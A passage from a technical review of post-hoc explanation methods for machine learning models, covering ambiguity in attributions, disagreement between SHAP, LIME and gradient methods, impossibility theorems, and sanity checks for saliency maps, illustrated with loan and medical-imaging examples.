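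Others read an attribution as a forecast of what would happen if the feature changed. Kumar and colleagues give a one-feature counterexample, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1 has an output of 2 and an attribution of +2. Any change to x would lower this person's output, because 2 is the maximum, even though the positive attribution seems to favor raising x. Four of the nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed made this kind of inference from a SHAP chart. One said of features with negative attributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

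Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the form of an explanation does not fix its claim, which also complicates any measurement of faithfulness.

### Where, but not what

A saliency map highlights a region of an image but doesn't show which property of that region influenced the model. The model in Holmberg's study labelled a slightly blurred photograph of a Komodo dragon "sidewinder", a kind of snake, with a probability of 24%. Guided Grad-CAM highlighted the tail, and Holmberg suggests that its shape may have been the reason. This is plausible because a tail looks much like a snake. But the tail's scales and colour occupy the same pixels, so the map could look the same if the model had relied on texture instead. Someone could test these two explanations by editing the picture to make the tail smooth without changing its shape. Tabular data has less of this ambiguity because a column heading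 such as "unpaid bill" already names the property.

### This rather than what?

An explanation depends on what the output is contrasted with, as the example of the horse labelled "great dane" showed. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives another example, in which Elmo's thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

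Shapley values and Integrated Gradients explain a prediction by comparing the input with a reference input. Suppose a risk score is twice the number of late payments plus the number of open loans, and an applicant with 3 late payments and 6 loans scores 12. An average applicant has 1 late payment and 5 loans, and scores 7. With this reference, late payments get an attribution of 4 and loans get 1. An applicant who only just qualified has 3 late payments and 2 loans, and scores 8. With that reference, late payments get 0 and loans get 4. Anyone who sees the attributions without the reference can easily misjudge the applicant's main problem.

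SHAP normally compares an output with the average output. Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no actual case with that average output, so the contrast may be one nobody had in mind. An applicant is more likely to ask why a score fell below the bank's threshold. With images, the contrast is usually a rival class. Holmberg thinks it strange to trust systems in serious matters if they cannot explain why an object is an elephant rather than a zebra.

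### Colours, cut-offs and minus signs

The way an explanation is displayed adds ambiguity that does not come from the model. Holmberg notes that Grad-CAM's original colours run from blue to red, with red for the areas that count most towards the label, while other methods use red for areas that count against it. The same red patch can therefore have opposite meanings. Scaling can hide how large the attributions are. If software stretches every map to the full range of colours, a largest attribution of 0.01 looks as strong as one of 0.9. Showing only the top feature can make a near tie look like a single cause. If three features have attributions of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the display hides two that count almost as much as the first.

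Negative attributions are confusing even when the colours are clear. When the model mistook a top hat for a cowboy hat, Holmberg's team could not decide what evidence for a "non-cowboy hat" would mean. One of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees could not see the point of the positive and negative values on the SHAP chart, and relied instead on a chart that does not show importance. A good legend would explain the colours and the scale, so that ambiguity is probably the easiest to remove.

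### Equally accurate models

Suppose every past applicant in the bank's records had either both flaws or neither. Four models then fit the records perfectly: one refuses because of the balance, one because of the bill, one if either flaw is present, and one only if both are. For an applicant with both flaws, the Shapley values for the balance and the bill are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), respectively. Each explanation is correct for its own model. The ambiguity arises when someone uses one of them to explain how the bank decides or what makes a borrower risky, because the records support the other models equally well.

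Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, investigated how much explanations change when developers retrain a network. They trained models repeatedly on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Between runs they changed only the random seed, the order of the training examples or the dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random). They then trained a simple classifier to tell, from the SHAP or Integrated Gradients attributions alone, which of two models had produced them. If the classifier is right in a fraction M of cases, the consistency of the pair is

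C = 1 − 2|M − 0.5|

Consistency is 100% if the classifier can only guess and 0% if it is always right. It averaged about 33% for neural networks and 94% for a support vector machine, which represented kernel methods. For four digit-reading networks that differed only in their seeds, the classifier was right 97% to 98% of the time, which gives a consistency of about 5%. Yet changing the seed hardly affected this architecture's digit-reading accuracy, which stayed at about 99.2%. Combining several networks into an ensemble did not solve the problem.

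The differences between explanations may be smaller than these figures suggest. The classifier detects any systematic difference, however small, so a slight shift in a few pixels could give the same score as a completely different map. The experiment shows that retraining detectably changes explanations, but not that a radiologist would draw different conclusions from them. The comparison with the support vector machine is also not very surprising, because its training problem has a single best solution and the seed therefore has little effect.

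### The story people add

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people supply their own story of how the model reached its decision. They distinguish causal attribution, an account of the steps that led to an output, from social attribution, the intentions people read into those steps. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes how people also ascribe intentions to one another in everyday life, whether or not those intentions are real.

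Their main case is a text classifier in two parts. A selector picks some words, and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the chosen words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably used nothing else. But people also make assumptions about why the selector chose those words, which the design doesn't guarantee. They may take the words as a summary made before any decision, or as evidence for a decision already made.

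Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a selector that takes a long, mixed review of a book holder and passes only the word "nice" to a predictor, which outputs "positive". The predictor did rely on that word, but the selector had in effect determined the output by leaving out the complaints. They also tried to guess real classifiers' decisions from only the positions of the selected words. On news articles with four possible topics, this worked 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the predictors used the positions.

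The proposed remedy changes the procedure so that one of the stories is true. The model first decides from the full text, the selector then picks words, and a final check confirms that those words alone lead to the same decision. The selected words are then certain to support the decision, though other words may have supported it too.

The loan applicant could make the same mistake. She may take (0.5, 0.5) to mean that the bank weighed her two flaws equally and added them up, so that fixing one would get her halfway to approval. In fact, fixing one flaw is enough for approval under one model and does not change the decision under the other.

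### Does it help to read the definition?

A defender of attributions could argue that they are ambiguous only to readers who don't know the definition. By definition, the Shapley values (0.5, 0.5) mean that each flaw adds 0.5 on average over the two orders, which is true of both loan models. A reader who knew the definition and the settings would conclude that the explanation cannot tell the applicant what to repair, and would find it incomplete but not ambiguous. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view, that evidence of this sort "has no inherent meaning" until someone interprets it. That goes too far for Shapley values, because their definition gives them a meaning. Sarpong and Commey hold that attributions have meaning relative to their assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

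The reply therefore works for specialists who know the method, can see its settings and use it only for questions it can help answer, but not for everyone with technical training. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the European Union's data protection law, experts also found the explanations hard to understand and some possibly misleading.

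The evidence is fairly clear that lay people often fail to notice when an explanation cannot answer a question. Xuan and colleagues gave 316 people, most with little knowledge of AI, explanations of a model that scored requests for a higher credit limit. About half saw SHAP charts. Six of the ten test questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had the SHAP chart and a brief note on its meaning recognised only 28.7% of these. The figure was 49.7% among those who had first questioned a chatbot that explained the chart's limits, and 65.7% when the chatbot also supplied a second explanation that did answer the question.

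Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4%, so participants probably did not improve only by answering "cannot tell" more often. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary use, because the chatbot drew on a list of common misreadings and participants took the test straight after the conversation. Even under these favourable conditions, they missed a third of the questions that the chart could not answer.

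A definition also can't supply information that a method leaves out, such as whether the shape or the texture of the tail mattered, or what a retrained network would do. The loan applicant who reads the definition carefully learns that she needs other information. Running the model twice more, each time with one flaw removed, would provide it.

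## How much do methods disagree, and can the disagreement be removed?

Someone who doubts an explanation can run a second method on the same prediction, but the two results often conflict. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used LIME, SHAP or gradient-based methods daily. Of the 25, 22 usually applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Later papers cite the second figure as 84%, though a sample of 25 gives only a rough idea of how common the problem is.

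### Six measures of agreement

The interviewees compared explanations by looking at the top features, their order and the signs of their attributions. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The interviewees rarely compared attribution values directly, because 24 of the 25 thought that numbers from different methods were not on the same scale.

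Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain why a bank's model refused a loan:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| Income | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Card balance | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Age | +0.05 | +0.02 |

Four of the measures take the k features with the largest attributions, ignoring signs, and report the share that match. The other two compare the order of any features the user selects. With k = 3, and all four features selected for the last two measures, the results are:

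| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top threes | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | features in both top threes with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | features in the same place in both top threes | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | features in the same place with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order | 5/6 |
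| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order) | 0.8 |

The same two explanations agree perfectly on one measure and by only a third on another. The applicant might care most about income, which counted against refusal in A and towards it in B, but four of the six measures ignore signs.

### How large the disagreement is

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and SmoothGrad. Gradient × Input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. They drew enough samples for the attributions to settle, and calculated the Shapley values exactly on the dataset with the fewest features, so approximation error explains little of the disagreement they found.

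That dataset, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, whom a risk-scoring program had labelled high or low risk. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but this comparison used the top five of only seven features. Any two sets of five must share at least three features, and two random sets share 71% of their features on average.

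The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. They also disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression, a much simpler model. On news articles, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, and most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1.

For photographs, agreement varied widely between pairs of methods. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both switched the same image regions on and off, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that feature size explains the gap. But the two comparisons also use different methods, and LIME and Kernel SHAP are closely related, so the experiment cannot establish the cause.

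### How people choose between conflicting explanations

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. Krishna and colleagues had chosen the pairs to show various levels of agreement, so the answers do not measure how often methods conflict. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7.0% of the time.

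About a third of the reasons participants gave were about the method in general, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third were about whether the explanation fit their intuition. One participant rejected an explanation because it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". A further 23% were preferences for LIME and SHAP on tabular data. An explanation that fits intuition is plausible, but a model can work in ways nobody expects, and discovering them is a main reason for explaining it.

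Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was. The sample is small, but these participants clearly had no shared procedure.

### Three chest X-ray networks

A choice of method can also change conclusions about the models themselves. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis. All three had an AUC above 0.99. (AUC measures how well a classifier separates classes; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

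By stability, Elangovan and Ting mean how little the heatmap for an image changes late in training. During the first ten rounds of training they kept most of each network fixed, and during the next ten they let deeper layers change too. They compared the heatmaps from round 8 with those from round 19. After scaling each map to run from 0 to 1, they kept the area above 0.2 and calculated

overlap = area highlighted in both maps / area highlighted in either map

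Elangovan and Ting used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both points, so corrected mistakes could not explain the changes. They produced the maps with two methods based on Grad-CAM, which gives each feature map a single weight. LayerCAM weights every cell separately, and Grad-CAM++ calculates its weights from higher-order derivatives. The researchers also calculated the correlation between the full maps, without the cut-off.

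| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3's explanations are the most stable under LayerCAM, while DenseNet201's are the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone who calls a network's explanations stable must name the explanation method.

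Their table suggests that one must also name the measure. ResNet50V2, which they describe as failing under both methods, has the highest correlation under both. One possible reason is that overlap favours large highlighted areas. For example, two random regions that each cover 80% of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67.

The overlaps also varied a lot from image to image, with standard deviations of 0.13 to 0.17, and the figures do not show whether the order would stay the same after retraining. A stable map is not necessarily a better one, because the networks' weights changed between rounds 8 and 19 and a faithful map may have had to change with them. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two gradient-based methods on three networks and measured consistency, not clinical correctness. They still recommend DenseNet201 where explanations matter because its overlap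 differed by only 1.3% between the methods, but the two methods are closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence for that advice.

### Different methods, different questions

Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right, because they may compute different things. Suppose a model's score is 2x1 + 3x2 and the input is (5, 1). The gradient is (2, 3), so x2 ranks first. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a reference of (0, 0) both give (10, 3), so x1 ranks first. An extra unit of x2 adds more to the score than an extra unit of x1, but x1 contributed 10 of the 13 points.

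This explains why, in Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and Gradient × Input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that the same split holds generally for linear models with continuous features. For these models, the gradient and SmoothGrad return the model's weights, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input return the weights multiplied by the input.

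Sarpong and Commey therefore hold that a disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the settings, not the model. Before anyone reports a disagreement, they recommend these checks:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output, and that they use the same features (pixels or regions, for example).
2. Compare how the methods fill in missing features, and which reference input they use.
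3. Measure each method's approximation error against a run with more samples or steps.
4. Call the disagreement substantive only if everything above matches.

Many of the conflicts that Krishna and colleagues counted would not pass the second check. The procedure is useful, but it misses some disagreements that come from the methods' definitions. For example, the bank model refuses an applicant if either of two flaws is present. For an applicant with both flaws, Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5) and occlusion gives (0, 0). The output, features, fill-in values and reference are the same, and both calculations are exact, so the procedure would count the disagreement as substantive. But the results differ because occlusion removes a flaw only from the full application, while the Shapley value also averages in the case where the other flaw is absent. Sarpong and Commey's general principle covers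 this case because it also requires the same perturbations, but their four steps omit this requirement.

Elangovan and Ting partly accept the reply and use it to strengthen their own case. They argue that if methods measure different things, a result from one method cannot support a general claim, just as a claim of statistical significance means little without the name of the test. That makes sense for researchers, but the loan applicant's only question is what to fix, and they need to know which method answers it.

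### Averaging and voting

If no single method is right for every purpose, one option is to combine several. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten attribution methods on ImageNet photographs and three sets of medical images. Each method ranked square patches of an image by importance. Xu and colleagues merged the rankings, either by averaging the attributions or by using election voting rules, and then masked the top 20 patches. A larger drop in the classifier's performance meant that the combined explanation had better identified the patches that mattered.

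Combining explanations without filtering them often gave worse results than using the best single method. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the classifier's score after masking, where lower is better, was 0.34 with the best single method, 0.37 with averaging and 0.35 to 0.39 with the voting rules. When Xu and colleagues first kept only a subset of explanations whose differences fitted the statistical assumptions behind the vote, the voting rules scored 0.30 to 0.32. But on a related score, which follows the model's predictions instead of its accuracy, the best single method still did better on the same images, at 0.34 against 0.37 to 0.43.

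A vote among explanation methods can find the right answer if the methods are independent and each tends to be right. They are not independent, because they all examine the same model and often share components. LIME and Kernel SHAP both fit a linear function to altered inputs, so their agreement on photographs is weak evidence that either is right. Methods that share a black reference image will all assign no importance to black pixels.

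Voting also requires a true ranking for the methods to approximate, and Xu and colleagues concede that there may not be one. When they checked their assumptions, they had to use the combined ranking instead. Their check therefore measures each method's distance from the consensus, which could itself be wrong.

The two bank models show how a majority vote among explanation methods can mislead. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients cannot distinguish the model in which either flaw is enough from the one that requires both. Occlusion can, but a vote among the three methods would discard its result. Averaging Shapley values with occlusion in the either-flaw model gives (0.25, 0.25), which measures neither what Shapley values measure nor what occlusion measures.

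A more modest approach is to treat disagreement between methods as a reason to look closer. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) display attributions from three methods beside the rules inside a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. Three specialists who tried the display found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, but the one without a background in explanation methods struggled to connect the rules with the attributions.

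### Regions where the methods agree

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) try to remove the causes of disagreement instead of averaging over it. They trace it to differences in how methods divide up interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and in how they treat correlated features.

In the either-flaw model, the two flaws interact, so the Shapley value of the high card balance, 0.5, averages a contribution of 1 with a contribution of 0. We can instead split the applications by whether there is an unpaid bill and compare each one only with others in its group. Among applicants with an unpaid bill, the balance makes no difference and every method gives it 0. Among the rest, the balance decides the outcome and every method gives a high balance 1. These two results are swapped in the model that requires both flaws, so the explanations now distinguish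 the models.

GRANITE searches for such splits automatically. It builds a decision tree that divides the data, choosing at each step the split that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen methods. A different split is needed when features are correlated. In one of Herbinger and colleagues' examples, a model contains the term 2x4, and x4 tends to be high when x3 is high. A method that fills in missing features independently attributes only the effect of the 2x4 term to x4, while a method that accounts for the correlation also attributes part of x3's effect to x4. Once the data are split by x3, the two methods agree.

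Herbinger and colleagues also applied GRANITE to models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. One split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. Three levels of splitting, which allow at most eight regions, left between 2% and 16% of the original disagreement, depending on the model and the methods compared.

The reduction is large, but the tree was built to reduce disagreement, and lower disagreement does not by itself make an explanation more informative. If every region held a single input that served as its own reference, all attributions would be 0 and all methods would agree. GRANITE avoids this extreme by requiring a minimum number of cases per region.

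The method also increases agreement partly by changing which people are compared. An applicant with an unpaid bill learns how she compares with others who have one, which may not be what she wanted to know. Herbinger and colleagues note that the method works best when effects change abruptly, since smooth interactions may need many regions. They tested it only on tabular data. For photographs, a split on the brightness of one pixel would mean little, and they suggest using concepts instead.

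### What the theorems rule out

Some disagreement will remain whatever researchers do. Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which starts from the observation that eight methods, not including Grad-CAM, each fit a simple function g, usually linear, to the model f over some neighbourhood of the input. The neighbourhood is vanishingly small for the plain gradient, a set of noisy copies of the input for SmoothGrad, and a set of copies with features switched off for LIME.

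Let d be the largest error that the best simple function makes anywhere in the input space. By the theorem, however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in another. This is because the explanation is itself a simple function, so its largest error is at least d, and any neighbourhood containing the point where that error occurs satisfies the theorem.

Suppose f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and the simple functions are straight lines. The best line is the constant 0.5, which is wrong by at most 0.5, so d = 0.5. The tangent at x = 0 is the constant 0, which is wrong by at most 0.01 when x is between −0.1 and 0.1, but by 1 at x = 1.

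Even with this result, there is a best explanation once someone has fixed the neighbourhood, the measure of error and the class of simple functions. If the model itself belongs to the simple class, d is 0 and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover the model in this special case, which favours the gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous features.

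They also tested the methods on a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change counting as better. LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when the alteration set features to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise. A benchmark that alters inputs in one way can therefore favour the methods that alter them in the same way.

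*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the reference, and linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

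A model with a single feature shows the idea. Let the reference be 0 and the input 1. Completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), whatever else the method does. Now compare

f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions x and 3x − 2x² are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so the attribution is 1 for each. But their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and −1, so a small increase in x raises the first function's output and lowers the second's. The attribution is the same for both, so it can't be used to predict which will happen. Someone who always predicts a rise will be right about models like x and wrong about models like 3x − 2x². Their success rates on the two kinds of model add up to 1, as they would if they guessed by tossing a coin.

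The argument extends to many features. One can reverse a model's behaviour near the input, then adjust the model farther away until the attributions return to their old values. This requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, and a question about inputs closer to the actual one than the reference is. The result also covers attempts to identify spurious features and to find changes that would reverse a decision.

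The theorem shows that people can be misled in this way, and the quadratic was chosen to make it happen. Experiments are needed to find out how often it happens with trained networks. The theorem also does not apply to every method. The plain gradient, for example, is not complete. In the example it gives 1 and −1, which correctly describe the effects of small changes, but it would be a poor guide to the effect of removing a feature altogether.

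*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result and criticizes this one. It argues that it is unsurprising that linear attributions fail on highly non-linear models, and that they also fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The criticism seems a little unfair, since a quadratic in one variable is also simple. The paper's positive result, for attributions to groups of features, is more useful. In the bank model that requires both flaws, for example, we can give the whole output of 1 to the pair instead of dividing it between the two flaws.

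Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. They report that this can outperform many more complex attribution methods. The number of runs needed depends on the question. With 20 features that are each present or absent, changing each feature on its own takes 20 runs, changing every pair takes another 190, and testing every combination takes more than a million.

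## Does the explanation depend on what the model learned?

A saliency map cannot explain what a model learned if the map would look the same whatever the model had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests for this, which any sound method should pass. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other uses a network trained on shuffled labels.

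### Random weights

The test with random weights has four steps:

1. Compute the saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In a variant, the researcher randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest trained, to see which layers a map depends on. Adebayo and colleagues applied both versions to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 stages, and to small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes).

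They measured similarity in four ways. They computed Spearman's rank correlation twice, once with the signs of the attributions and once without. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch, and HOG, which compares the directions in which edges run in each part of the maps.

Adebayo and colleagues passed the gradient and Grad-CAM because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its map barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on the guided backpropagation map, also failed, although Holmberg's participants often preferred it. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, because on Inception v3 its SSIM scores clustered with those of the two methods that failed.

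Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, but fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when signs were included.

A six-pixel image shows how this can happen. Four pixels are black background (0) and two belong to a white stroke (1). If the slopes at the stroke are 2 and 3 in the trained network, Gradient × Input gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 3). If the slopes are −3 and 1 in a random network, it gives (0, 0, 0, 0, −3, 1). The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.92 when signs are ignored and 0.2 when they are kept. The stroke stands out in both maps because multiplying by 0 erases the background, whatever the network has learned.

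### Shuffled labels

For the other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. They trained a new network until its answers matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorising the examples, and on new images it does no better than guessing. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

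The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. With Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, the signs changed but the digit stayed visible. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. In their medical example, if a map of a CT scan stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, the map could not have explained how scans relate to diagnoses.

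### Why an outline looks convincing

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no model and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looks strikingly like a guided backpropagation map. People expect a bird classifier to respond to a bird's shape, so they readily accept a bird's outline as the reason for the label, even though the outline that makes the map plausible comes from the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues call this a risk of confirmation bias.

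Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why outlines appear in a very small network, which applies one 3 × 3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The slope for a pixel depends only on which of the nine results around it are positive. In an area of uniform brightness, these results are all alike, so every pixel gets the same slope. The slope changes at an edge because the pattern of positive results changes there. This happens even if the filter is random. They suggest that something similar may hold for deeper networks, but they did not prove it.

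### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the maps for a trained network and a random one can look alike because both are right. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the digit may be the correct thing to highlight for both networks. Many ImageNet photographs show a single centred object, which may cause the same problem.

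They therefore designed tasks for which the right map would look different after training:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both were 99% accurate.
- They combined two photographs in one image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label.

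On all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of the trained networks differed visibly from those of random networks. In the tasks with two objects, the trained networks' maps highlighted the relevant object.

Guided backpropagation therefore does depend on the model to some extent. But Yona and Greenfeld tried only one other method, the plain gradient, and judged example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. An outline that survives randomisation is also little help to an engineer who wants to know which part of a bird mattered. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that a carefully designed randomisation test may be too weak to separate the methods in use.

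The result also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three networks that find and label objects in a picture. They scored the changes in the saliency maps on six visual criteria, using only 15 images. Guided backpropagation scored 7 with the first network, 5 with the second and 1 with the third. The first network lacks the ReLU units that guided backpropagation modifies, so the method works much like the plain gradient there.

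### Noise gets the best score

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation test. But it clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients when they blurred the regions each method highlighted and measured how much the model's output dropped. They traced the conflict to two faults in the randomisation test.

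One fault is in the measurement of similarity. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and the factor is small. A procedure that ignored the model and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage in this test.

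The other fault is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of signals is ten times as strong as another of equal size, Binder and colleagues' formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of contributing more after randomisation.

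Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a copy of a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should therefore have changed little, and the test would have penalised it for that. Binder and colleagues recommend the test only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, and advise against ranking methods by how much their maps change.

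### Two revised versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. Their smooth version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before the comparison, to cancel much of the noise. Gradient-based methods then did worse, and guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

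Their efficient version does without a similarity measure. It compares the entropy of the map before and after all the weights become random:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy here measures how evenly the attributions are spread across value ranges. If six of eight pixels fall in one range and two in another, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If randomisation then spreads them evenly over four ranges, the entropy rises to 2 bits and the score is 1.47. The calculation ignores position, so the score would be 0 if the highlight moved from a dog's face to the lawn but the attributions kept the same values.

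With the efficient version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient-based methods that had ranked above it in 2018. Random attributions ranked lower than in the original test, as they should, but in some settings Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked lower still. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. The better of the two new versions scored higher than the original in all 16 settings (0.55 to 0.74, against 0.52 to 0.69), but many of the differences were within the variation between runs. Every explanation changed to some degree when the weights did, so all the methods passed on a yes-or-no basis.

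The choice of measure still affects the result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a map built into an image classifier kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, which looks like a failure, but the top tenth of its patches overlapped with the original's by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Some researchers now choose their measures for this reason. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model, uses Pearson's correlation because a large number of attributions near zero would inflate Spearman's, as the zeros did in the six-pixel example.

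### Adding a constant to every pixel

A map should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested this with two networks that classify digits identically. One takes pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the other takes the same pictures on a scale from −1 to 0. Only the constants in the first layer differ:

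b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Here w stands for the layer's weights and m for the shift, which is −1 for every pixel. The new constants cancel the shift, so everything after the first layer is the same.

Suppose the score depends on a single pixel with value x and is 2x on the first scale. On the second scale, it must be 2x + 2. A white pixel is 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 on both.

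| Attribution of the white pixel | Scale 0 to 1 | Scale −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient × Input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, reference 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 2 | 2 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in their digit networks. They also found that the black reference fails if the shift differs from pixel to pixel.

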